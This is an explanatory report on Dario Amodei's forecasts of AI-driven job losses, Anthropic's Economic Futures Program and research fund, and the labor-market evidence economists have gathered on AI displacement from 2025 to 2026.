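# Anthropic's Economic Futures Program and Dario Amodei's warnings about AI job losses, 2025 to 2026

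## Amodei's warning of May 2025 and how he has changed it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. In an interview published by the news site Axios on 28 May 2025, he warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20%. A month later Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program, which funded outside research on AI and work, held policy symposia and published economic data. In June 2026 the program grew into a $200 million research fund. Over the same period the company has published findings that fit the warning poorly. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, sees no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far.

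Amodei, who was 42 when he gave the interview, had overseen research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He left with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they started Anthropic in 2021. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in late 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, so its customers are largely the employers whose hiring he was forecasting.

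In the interview, which ran in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, he said AI's makers "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He wanted to jar government and rival companies into preparing. He acknowledged the contradiction between his warning and his day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code.

The famous sentence about half of entry-level jobs is the Axios writers' paraphrase of Amodei. The only jobs figure they quote directly is from a scenario he sketched, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Taken literally, that 20% is not an unemployment rate, because it would include students and pensioners.

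### Two forecasts

The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. It excludes jobless people who have stopped looking. The US rate was 4.2% in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*), or about 7 million people in a labor force of about 170 million. A rate of 10% would mean 17 million unemployed, about 10 million more than in June 2026, and a rate of 20% would mean 34 million, about 27 million more.

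Entry-level white-collar work is a looser term for the first office jobs that graduates take, such as junior programmer, paralegal or analyst. US statistics have no category by that name, so nobody can say exactly how many jobs "half" would be. Amodei described the work by its tasks when he spoke to CNN the day after the Axios piece. Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview* lists these as summarizing a document, turning a pile of sources into a report, and writing code. Amodei said AI was already as good at them as a smart college student.

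Axios set the two forecasts side by side. *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (Morris, 2025), published the same day, presented them as cause and effect, with the lost jobs driving up unemployment. Neither forecast implies the other. Economists call it displacement when a machine takes over someone's job or the demand for a kind of work, and a displaced worker who finds another job or stops looking for work does not add to unemployment. If 10 million people lost their jobs and half of them stopped looking, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.2% to only about 7.3%. An ordinary recession can also push unemployment to 10% without any contribution from AI.

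The predicted job losses also don't match the predicted unemployment well. Losing half of all entry-level office jobs would raise unemployment to 10% by itself only if there were about 20 million such jobs and nobody who lost one found other work. Reaching 20% would require about 54 million such jobs, nearly a third of the labor force. Unemployment could therefore reach the upper end of Amodei's range only if many experienced staff also lost their jobs, or if a slump in spending spread to the rest of the economy.

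The forecast's window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, counting from the interview. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, which rules out the fastest version of the forecast but not the slower ones.

### The argument, step by step

Axios described a path to mass job loss that "Amodei and others" fear, which leaves it unclear whose argument it is. The argument starts with the claim that AI companies keep improving their models until the models match or beat people at more and more tasks. Researchers use "exposure" to mean the degree to which AI can do an occupation's tasks or is already doing them. An exposed job can survive for a long time because someone still has to do the remaining tasks and check the results.

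The next step in Amodei's warning is a shift from augmentation, in which AI helps a person do a task, to automation, in which it does the task in the person's place. He told CNN that 60% of use was augmentation and 40% automation, and that the gap was closing. He told Axios that companies would tip toward automation in "as little as a couple of years or less". Outsiders can follow this shift, at least among Claude's users, through the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's published data on what people use Claude for.

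The Axios writers describe in their own words how automating tasks leads to lost jobs. They say employers see the savings "almost overnight", stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace staff with agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole pieces of work unattended. That sequence explains why the young would suffer first, since a hiring freeze affects people who don't yet have a job. The word "bloodbath" and the figure of tens of millions of jobs are also the writers' own. As early signs, they listed cuts of 6,000 jobs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike, but the article includes a statement naming AI only from CrowdStrike.

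The claim that AI differs from earlier waves of technology remains, on the grounds that it moves faster and reaches more occupations at once. Axios made that point in May without attributing it to Amodei. He made it himself on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, where he repeated the entry-level forecast. He expected the impact to be broad and faster than with past technology, and he added the condition "without intervention".

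The employers' decision is the least certain of these steps. A company that can do the same work with fewer people could instead keep its staff and do more work, and the models don't determine which it will choose, as Amodei has since said.

### The essay of January 2026

He published the full argument on 26 January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. It begins with farming as an example of how automation normally affects jobs. Early machines made parts of a farmer's job quicker, and wages rose. Later machines took over most of the job, but farmers still gained, because a person whose machine does 90% of the work can spend the whole day on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and by then factories needed workers. Amodei writes that he "would bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course.

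Speed is one reason, though he grants that speed alone would make the transition more painful without preventing a recovery. Breadth matters more to his case. A junior analyst displaced from finance could once have moved to consulting or law, which call for similar abilities, but AI is advancing in all of these fields at once. He also expects it to be good at whatever new jobs the economy creates. He therefore calls AI a "general labor substitute", meaning that it replaces human labor as such rather than one kind of it, as the threshing machine did. He adds that AI seems to match weaker performers first and then stronger ones across many fields, so it could leave behind people of lower intellectual ability, who can't solve the problem by retraining. People usually stay employed doing the tasks a machine can't, but with AI these gaps close quickly because developers collect the tasks a model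 fails at and train the next model on them.

In the essay, Amodei also answers the objection that companies adopt technology slowly. He thinks AI more capable than everyone may be only one or two years away, and he allows up to five years for the job losses because companies will take time to adopt it. He is less sure about work that needs a human touch, but he doubts there is enough of it for everyone.

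Economists usually answer such warnings with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even if AI is better at everything, both sides gain when people specialize in the work where AI's lead is smallest. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even small costs of dealing with them could wipe out the gain, and that wages might be very low in any case. The unemployment rate would not reflect those low wages, because people would still have jobs.

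He also conceded that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and complained that some readers had missed his time range and thought he was saying it already was.

His wording had since changed. Axios had written that AI "could wipe out" half of the jobs. In January Amodei wrote in one place that it could "displace" them and in another that it "will disrupt" them. The second wording is more certain but vaguer, since a disrupted job may change rather than disappear. The essay's discussion of work does not include the 10–20% unemployment figure.

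### From the Jevons paradox to lasting job loss

On 5 May 2026 Amodei appeared in New York beside Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, and sounded far more cheerful. He said that if you automate 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, interpreted this as a new narrative based on the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

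Whether the paradox saves jobs depends on demand. Say AI takes over nine tenths of the work in drafting a contract, so a lawyer who used to finish one a week now finishes ten. The firm keeps all its lawyers if clients want ten times as many contracts. If they want only five times as many, half the lawyers have nothing to do. Amodei also acknowledged at the same event that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that a system under that much strain may not adjust smoothly.

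This was a change of emphasis, since Amodei already held both views. The January essay uses the same 90% and 10% to describe a stage that farming passed through on the way to needing hardly any farmers. He also used them in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), where he also forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Bloomberg broadcast the interview on 10 June, but a photo caption in Lichtenberg's July article dates it to 30 April, five days before the event with Dimon.

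In his 10 June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes further on one point. He sees "a decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and suggests this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human cognition so broadly. He adds in a footnote that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox. Anthropic's accompanying policy framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes a milder claim, that some displacement may be intrinsic but nobody can say how much.

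The substance of Amodei's warning changed. In the Axios interview, he described a shock and discussed how many jobs could be lost and how soon. In January he explained why displaced workers might have nowhere to go, but he still allowed that the labor market might eventually adapt. By June he was treating permanent loss as a case governments should plan for, with long-term income support if demand for labor falls permanently. However, the June essay gives no figure for jobs or unemployment, and "a decent possibility" is a modest claim that would be hard to disprove.

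The deadline has also become less clear. Amodei first said "one to five years" in May 2025 and was still saying it in 2026. Five years from the first warning is May 2030, but if the period restarts each time he repeats the forecast, it already extends into 2031. The earlier date is the right one for judging the forecast.

His statements since September 2026 add little to the forecast. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported on 25 November that he was warning of the loss of some entry-level office jobs within five years. *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in early December he said risks to employment could affect how fast the United States deploys AI, and that he opposed a unilateral pause by the US industry. He had similarly told Axios in 2025 that AI was like a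 train that people can steer but not stop.

### Hype, and the answers of other executives

Critics objected from the start that the warning also serves as advertising, because a company that sells automation gains when customers believe it works. In *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, Romero (2025) replies "Then stop" to executives who say that the product they are building will take people's jobs.

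Amodei first answered skeptics in the Axios interview, where he said they should ask themselves what happens if the warning is right. That is a reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is true. A better argument is the tax on AI companies' revenue that he suggested in the same interview. He said the tax was plainly against his economic interest, though suggesting it costs him nothing until a legislature takes it up. On *60 Minutes* he said that people could already verify some of Anthropic's claims and that others would depend on the future, adding "we're not always gonna be right". In the Bloomberg interview he rejected the label "doom marketing" and pushed back against critics such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

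By 2026 the suspicion of commercial motives had shifted from Amodei's warnings to his reassurances. Lichtenberg wondered in May whether Amodei had softened his tone because Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced difficult regulators. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed a Business Insider report on a wider turn toward talk of productivity and opportunity by Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others. The report linked this turn to their companies' plans to go public. If commercial motives can explain the alarm and the reassurance equally well, they are little help in judging the forecast.

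Others in the industry disagreed more about AI's effects than about its capabilities. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in January 2025 that AI would probably do the work of a mid-level engineer at the company that year. The investor Kai-Fu Lee went well beyond Amodei and, according to Morris, called a prediction that AI would displace 50% of all jobs by 2027 "uncannily accurate".

Altman offered the main contrast to Amodei in 2025. Axios quoted his September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, in which he imagined a lamplighter astonished by today's prosperity. The example supports optimism about the long run, but the lamplighter's trade disappeared, and Amodei's warning is about people in that position. By June 2026 Altman was discussing how to share the gains. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to talk about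 giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies, including OpenAI, through a public wealth fund.

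## What the Economic Futures Program has done

Anthropic was already collecting data on AI and work when Amodei gave his warning, although the Economic Futures Program came afterwards. It started the Anthropic Economic Index in February 2025 and announced the Economic Advisory Council, a panel of outside economists, on 28 April. Amodei's Axios interview followed on 28 May and the program on 27 June. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) introduced the program as a follow-up to Amodei's "dire predictions", which the timing suggests.

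### The advisers and the data

Two accounts of the announcement, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications* and Shapiro's *Anthropic Forms Economic Advisory Council to Guide AI Impact Research*, list the same eight members:

- Tyler Cowen, George Mason University
- Oeindrila Dube, University of Chicago
- John Horton, MIT
- Anton Korinek, University of Virginia
- John List, University of Chicago
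- Ioana Marinescu, University of Pennsylvania
- Tomas Philipson, former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers
- Silvana Tenreyro, London School of Economics (LSE), formerly on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates

Some weeks later, Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* put the membership at ten but did not name the other two. Anthropic had planned to enlarge the group, which may explain the difference.

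The council's role is advisory. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by PYMNTS that it wanted the council's input on where to expand the research behind the Index. Korinek told Hendrick that his role was to guide research and comment on Anthropic's assessments of AI's economic effects. Neither description includes any power to make decisions, such as what the company publishes or whom it funds. Korinek took no pay, to stay independent as a researcher.

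The Index draws on people's conversations with Claude, which a system called Clio analyzes in bulk in a way meant to protect users' privacy. The founding paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), matched millions of conversations to the work tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation. A request to find the error in a web page's code, for example, would count toward a programming task, whatever the user's occupation. Adding up the matches shows which tasks, and so which occupations, account for most of Claude's use. The Index also separates automation, in which users hand Claude whole tasks, from augmentation, in which they work through tasks with it. By October 2025 use had shifted toward automation, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025).

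That trend supports one step in Amodei's argument, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a job. A delegated task may replace an hour of a junior analyst's time, or it may be something nobody would have paid an analyst to do. The first Index also covered only Claude's Free and Pro plans, so it left out companies' own accounts, and eWeek's *Understanding AI’s Impact on the Economy* pointed out that nobody could verify whether a given conversation was for work. Anthropic widened the coverage in a September 2025 report on adoption by businesses and across regions.

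Even with wider coverage, Claude's users are not a representative sample of the workforce. Claude is a favorite of software developers, and across Europe people use it most for coding, so the Index probably makes AI look more like a programmer's tool than it is. Its shares can also mislead. If programmers double their use of Claude and lawyers keep theirs steady, the legal share falls. Data from rival companies would help, and some now exist. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of which occupations generative AI can assist, cites several Anthropic reports and a 2026 Google report on how people use Gemini.

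### Small grants and two symposia

Anthropic launched the program to give grants for outside research, hold forums where researchers and officials could work on policy, and extend the Index so that people could follow the same measures over time (Anthropic, 2025). That same week, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said on a podcast that he hoped Amodei would take an evidence-based approach. He said OpenAI worked with every kind of business and had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level jobs wholesale.

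Anthropic offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000, called Economic Futures Research Awards. It also offered $5,000 in credits for using Claude in the analysis, and advice on working with the Index data. It wanted economists with strong quantitative training, including PhD students, and asked them to share findings within six months. The work didn't have to be peer-reviewed. Suggested questions included how fast AI creates jobs compared with how fast it displaces them, and which workers move successfully into new roles.

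Albergotti reported that Anthropic planned to make 20 to 50 awards. The total in cash would have been between $200,000, for 20 awards of the minimum amount, and $2.5 million, for 50 of the maximum. Four months earlier, OpenAI had started a larger scheme for academics, which involved 15 research institutions and was worth $50 million in funding, computing and credits (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

There appears to be no public list of who received the awards or what they published. The program's page, which no longer accepts applications, names no grantees. The first awards were due in mid-August 2025, so the first findings should have come out by about February 2026. Some may well have appeared as ordinary working papers, but without a list readers can't tell which papers the program paid for or how many projects produced no results.

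The symposia are better documented. Anthropic held the first in Washington in September 2025 with Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy. Applicants submitted two- to three-page briefs, each proposing a policy that a government or organization could adopt within 18 months. Anthropic paid the chosen speakers a fee and covered their travel. Some winners gave short talks and others attended without presenting, according to Anthropic's *Economic Futures Symposium proposals*. Amodei opened the half-day event by asking how society could share the wealth AI creates. Cowen, of the advisory council, then interviewed Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy at the time. The school's account, *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI’s impacts*, also describes a talk by Andreas Kern, who teaches there, on using AI to warn central banks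 of financial trouble, but gives no attendance figure.

The proposals contributed to nine groups of policy ideas that Anthropic published in October, though it did not endorse them all. Earlier that autumn, Anthropic had committed $10 million to expand the program. That was four times the maximum cash cost of the original awards, though it also had to cover more symposia.

The second symposium took place at the LSE on 5 November 2025 and opened the program's European branch. The LSE and Anthropic jointly chose the speakers from an open call. Anthropic expected more than a hundred experts from government, universities and civil society, but LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities* (2025), published two days later, doesn't give the attendance. Peter McCrory presented the latest Index findings. Other speakers included Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work and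 the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy. The day ended with roundtables on labor markets and automation, taxes and social insurance, and what governments can measure.

The European branch came with grants and Claude credits for researchers in the UK and the EU, and with more detailed data on how people there use Claude. In the early data, British users turned to Claude most for academic research, writing and teaching material. Germans used it unusually often per head to calibrate and repair equipment, and in France questions about restaurants, shopping and nightlife were four times as common as the world average. These figures measure what people ask Claude about, so they are weak evidence of what happens to jobs.

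### The $200 million fund

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic replaced the small grants with an Economic Futures Research Fund of $200 million, twenty times the previous autumn's commitment. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, found "scant details" that day of how it would work. Anthropic published the details on 22 July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Most projects are to cost between $5 million and $30 million, so the money would cover roughly six to 40 projects of that size. The Fund won't directly pay for anything below $1 million, which is twenty times the largest of the old awards. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't apply on their own. PhD students, who were among the people Anthropic had in mind in 2025, now need an institution and a much bigger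 project.

Anthropic thinks it can do the most good by funding large projects. It also admitted that it had struggled to manage many small grants at once. It had originally planned to make at most 50, so it seems to have struggled with a fairly modest number, unless the extra $10 million paid for many more. The company would still support small pilots if a partner ran them as a group.

The subject of the research has changed along with its size. The 2025 awards were mainly for finding out what AI does to work, whereas the Fund is mainly for finding out what would help. Its agenda has five priorities:

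- **Workplaces:** experiments that assign companies or teams at random to different ways of introducing AI, for instance comparing systems designed with the workers against systems imposed from above.
- **Moving between jobs:** trials of retraining, job placement, and apprenticeships for professions in which AI has absorbed the junior tasks.
- **Income support:** changes to unemployment insurance, which assumes that joblessness is temporary, and long-running payments large enough to live on.
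- **A stake in AI's growth:** tests of investment accounts or dividends that would give people a share of the gains before any disruption, and of the taxes that might pay for them.
- **Public investment:** pilots that pay people to work in schools, libraries or community health, including guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed.

One study Anthropic suggests in its research agenda is a statewide "fire drill" for retraining. Organizers would rapidly expand several promising programs to job seekers to learn how well the programs would work in a major disruption. A course that places 200 people a year in good jobs may fail with 20,000 because there are too few teachers or local job openings. The agenda doesn't specify a design, and researchers would need a fair comparison, which they could perhaps get by starting in some counties earlier than in others.

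A drill held in normal times would show whether agencies can enroll and train people quickly, but not whether those people could find work when jobs are scarce, because employers would still be hiring. If Amodei is right that AI will also be good at the new jobs the economy creates, there will be too few jobs for displaced workers, however good the courses are.

In June, Anthropic promised news of a first pilot soon, but on 24 November 2026 its *Economic Futures* page listed the priorities and no awards. The Fund has therefore not yet produced any evidence, though four months is a short time to choose and set up a trial costing tens of millions of dollars. The Fund is also unlikely to settle whether Amodei's forecast is right, because most of its studies would test remedies.

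Anthropic also put $150 million into Claude Corps, which will pay 1,000 early-career workers $85,000 each to spend a year helping nonprofits use Claude. The first 100 are due to begin in October 2026. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) covered the launch under a headline that quoted an objection to it, "The fox can’t guard the henhouse".

By October Anthropic doubted that the $200 million research fund was enough. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it pledged 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and gave AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches". Even at the June valuation of $965 billion, those shares would be worth about $48 billion, or 240 times the research fund. Anthropic will own the new fund outright. The money could go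 to large donations or direct payments to particular groups of people, but the company has not set how much, if any, will go to displaced workers.

### Can Anthropic study its own product?

Anthropic sells the product its economists study and controls the data on how people use that product. Under the 2025 plan, its own staff chose the grantees. Its investors could lose money if research turned customers or legislators against AI.

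When the program began, Albergotti reported that critics had accused Anthropic of using AI safety and regulation to gain power and raise its valuation. A TIME newsletter described the Anthropic Futures Forum, a separate event at Washington's Union Station, as an "advertisement" for the company's technology and its "self-proclaimed good intentions". Both complaints concern Anthropic's motives in general, and neither identifies a finding that the company distorted or suppressed.

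Anthropic's own documents give more specific grounds for concern. In a job advertisement for a research economist, Anthropic said the team's work would shape product decisions as well as policy discussions. The economists now belong to the Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads, and one of its first recruits, Zoë Hitzig, joined to connect the economists' work to model training. In 2025, the program's suggested research topics included how policy could remove barriers to AI adoption by small businesses, a reasonable subject, though a good answer would also help Anthropic sell more.

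Korinek joined the council unpaid to protect his independence. In March 2026, Waters (2026) reported in *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* that he was taking leave from the University of Virginia to join the company's economics team. Anthropic says he leads work there on how AI could transform economic activity. By the standard he set in 2025, his research there is not independent. That doesn't mean his earlier advice was slanted. He and his Virginia colleague Lee Lockwood had proposed studying taxes on AI that would reduce Anthropic's revenue, and the company published the idea.

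Anthropic has another link to the economists whom governments consult. The American Conservative reported that Charles Jones of Stanford had recently joined a research body founded by Anthropic when the Federal Reserve named him as one of the leaders of a task force on productivity and jobs. The AI investor Marc Andreessen is another leader, so others in the AI industry also have ties to the task force.

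Anthropic has opened the research to some outside scrutiny. Sarah Heck, who ran Anthropic's policy programs at the launch, said the research should not have "predetermined outcomes", according to BusinessGhana's *As job losses loom, Anthropic launches program to track AI’s economic fallout*. That is easy to say, but Anthropic also releases the Index datasets, so other economists can rerun the analysis and dispute its conclusions. They can't check whether Clio sorted the underlying conversations correctly, because those are private. The advisory council brings in outside criticism, though its members' comments are not published. An outside institution helped choose the speakers at the LSE.

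The best evidence of independence is that Anthropic publishes results its chief executive might not welcome, such as McCrory's finding of no significant effect so far. People Anthropic interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs, but they also described reduced hiring. Axios expected the damage to begin that way, so the study only partly contradicts Amodei. A finding of little harm goes against Amodei's forecast but not against the company's interests, because Anthropic's main customers are employers, who would presumably prefer to buy a product that isn't putting people out of work.

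The grants are harder to check than the Index. Anyone can download the Index data and look for mistakes, but outsiders would need to know whom Anthropic funded and whom it turned down in 2025 to check whether it favored researchers likely to agree with it. The July agenda for the $200 million doesn't describe an outside panel to select projects. It does call for researchers to share what they learn publicly as they go, which would make unwelcome results harder to suppress.

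## What economists answer and what the data show

Most economists who study AI expect it to become much more capable by 2030, but few expect mass unemployment to follow. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected predictions from academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with a proven record and the public. On average, the economists saw a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, where "rapid" meant AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even with rapid progress, the experts expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. Amodei's forecast implies a loss of about that size by 2030. The experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and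 less about how soon it would arrive.

### The main objections

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, and his colleague Neil Thompson object to counting the tasks AI can do and treating the total as lost jobs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues in its summary that transformative AI "will not simply eliminate jobs; it will reshape the value of human expertise". The effect on a job depends on which tasks AI takes over. If software takes over a bookkeeper's data entry, the hard judgments remain, so fewer people are qualified for the job and it pays better. If the software makes the judgments and leaves the data entry, almost anyone can do the job and the pay falls. Amodei answers that the share of work left to people shrinks with each new model. Autor and Thompson don't rule that out, since their framework extends to a future in which human labor is obsolete.

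Kathryn Anne Edwards, a labor economist and Bloomberg columnist, argues in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* that "it takes a while for firms to really adjust". Good support for this comes from SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. About 20% of US firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau. Only 5% report any effect on employment, and as many of those report gains as losses. Companies bought personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable returns didn't appear until the late 1990s. Amodei allows for slow adoption, but for five years at most.

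The third objection is that cheaper output raises demand and creates new kinds of work. Advisor Perspectives (2026) quotes a paper by Autor and co-authors, who found that new work "serves as a countervailing force to automation". This work goes disproportionately to younger and relatively well-educated workers, the group Amodei is worried about. But *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, then fell to about half as many over the next thirty years. Amodei also expects AI to do the new work, and history is not a real test of that because earlier machines couldn't learn new jobs as they appeared.

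Edwards calls the idea of a permanently idle class "borderline absurd". She points out that the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months, and argues that too few people work in jobs exposed to AI for the worst predictions to come true. The second claim is doubtful, because Korinek and his co-authors count 62.4% of US employment, or roughly 100 million workers, in management, professional, sales and office occupations, where people use AI most. Edwards also cites the pandemic, when some 22 million people lost their jobs and the labor market recovered within three years because people started spending again. But restaurants needed waiters when they reopened, whereas an employer who has automated a job has no need to rehire the person who did it.

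Anton Korinek is the clearest example of an economist who finds the warning plausible. In 2024, before he joined Anthropic, he modeled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless the government redistributes income. He and his colleagues now say they can't rule out unemployment near 12% by 2030, though they don't predict it. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published "We Must Act Now", in which sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation, though one can support preparation without accepting Amodei's numbers.

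### Has displacement begun?

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labor force had shrunk by 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million, so roughly as many people had jobs as a year earlier, despite the lower unemployment rate. If displaced workers were giving up looking for work, the number of people outside the labor force who want a job should be rising. It fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, although one month's change is weak evidence.

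A national rate can hide trouble in particular occupations, so researchers compare workers who are more and less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs other firms' payrolls. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of their work a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the three least exposed fifths grew about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones.

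The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened steadily, mostly because of reduced hiring. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors conclude there is no widespread displacement.

They describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of AI's effect. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for interest rates and remote work. It is concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, which they measured with the Anthropic Economic Index. However, the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records.

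AI alone doesn't easily explain the timing. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal note that hiring in exposed occupations started falling around 2022, when the models could do very little and the Federal Reserve had just begun raising interest rates. With extra controls, the decline in entry-level employment becomes notable only in 2024, when AI is a more plausible cause. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) attributes the weak hiring of 2025 to a mediocre economy. Teenagers also struggled to find summer work that year, though AI wasn't doing jobs such as lifeguarding. Edwards thinks a weak labor market would explain nearly everything happening to young workers. A weak market explains why the young suffer first, but it less easily explains why the gap between exposed and less exposed young people kept widening into mid-2026, as national unemployment came down.

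For Anthropic's own test, which uses unemployment, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory scored each occupation in March 2026 by the share of its working time that goes to tasks for which people use Claude at work, counting assistance at half the weight of automation. They found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the most exposed quarter of workers, compared with workers with no exposure. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession but might miss a smaller effect. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant. The two findings are compatible because a graduate who never got a first job has no previous occupation for the survey to record. SIEPR, using a different measure of exposure,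 also found no sign of an AI effect on unemployment. Since 2022 the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed.

Yale's Budget Lab tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, which should change unusually fast if AI is restructuring the economy. In October 2025 the lab found the mix broadly stable. This method is a good way to spot a large upheaval, whatever its cause, but it would miss a hiring freeze that affected only the youngest workers in each occupation.

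The most worrying figure for office workers came from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US in November 2026. They found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied, because employers had hired fewer people rather than laid more off. They suggested AI as a possible cause, but a comparison with the old trend also includes the effects of everything else that has changed, such as higher interest rates and the correction after companies over-hired in the pandemic. The shortfall is also small compared with Amodei's forecast. Even if AI had caused all of it and all 1.5 million people were looking for work, they would account for about 0.9 percentage points of unemployment.

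### McCrory and Amodei

McCrory summarized 18 months of Anthropic's research in an essay he posted on X in July 2026. With newer government data, he again found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates, though he acknowledged weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. In a forecast quoted by Lichtenberg, he said he doesn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI".

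He attributes this to AI's abilities, which remain "stubbornly jagged". Every occupation on the Labor Department's list includes at least one task that Claude doesn't handle. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) reproduces his evidence that expertise still matters, because people who know their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better from its mistakes.

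Lichtenberg goes too far in thinking that McCrory's data undermine both the size and the timing of Amodei's original forecast. McCrory's prediction covers the year to July 2027, while Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. Both men would be right if unemployment stayed near 4% until July 2027 and then rose by six percentage points in the next 34 months. That would be a severe shock, but the Great Recession raised unemployment from 5% to 10% in about two years.

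The two also agree about the present. Amodei conceded in January that AI probably wasn't displacing jobs yet, and both see young workers in exposed occupations as the most vulnerable. They disagree mainly about whether AI makes skilled people more valuable, as McCrory says, or is a "general labor substitute", as Amodei calls it. McCrory's evidence counts against the idea that AI is already such a substitute, but it comes from the models people were using up to mid-2026 and can't show what a model will do in 2029. McCrory also argues that a few tasks in research or software may resist automation and limit how fast AI displaces people, whereas Amodei expects such gaps in AI's abilities to close quickly.

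### Could unemployment reach 10–20%?

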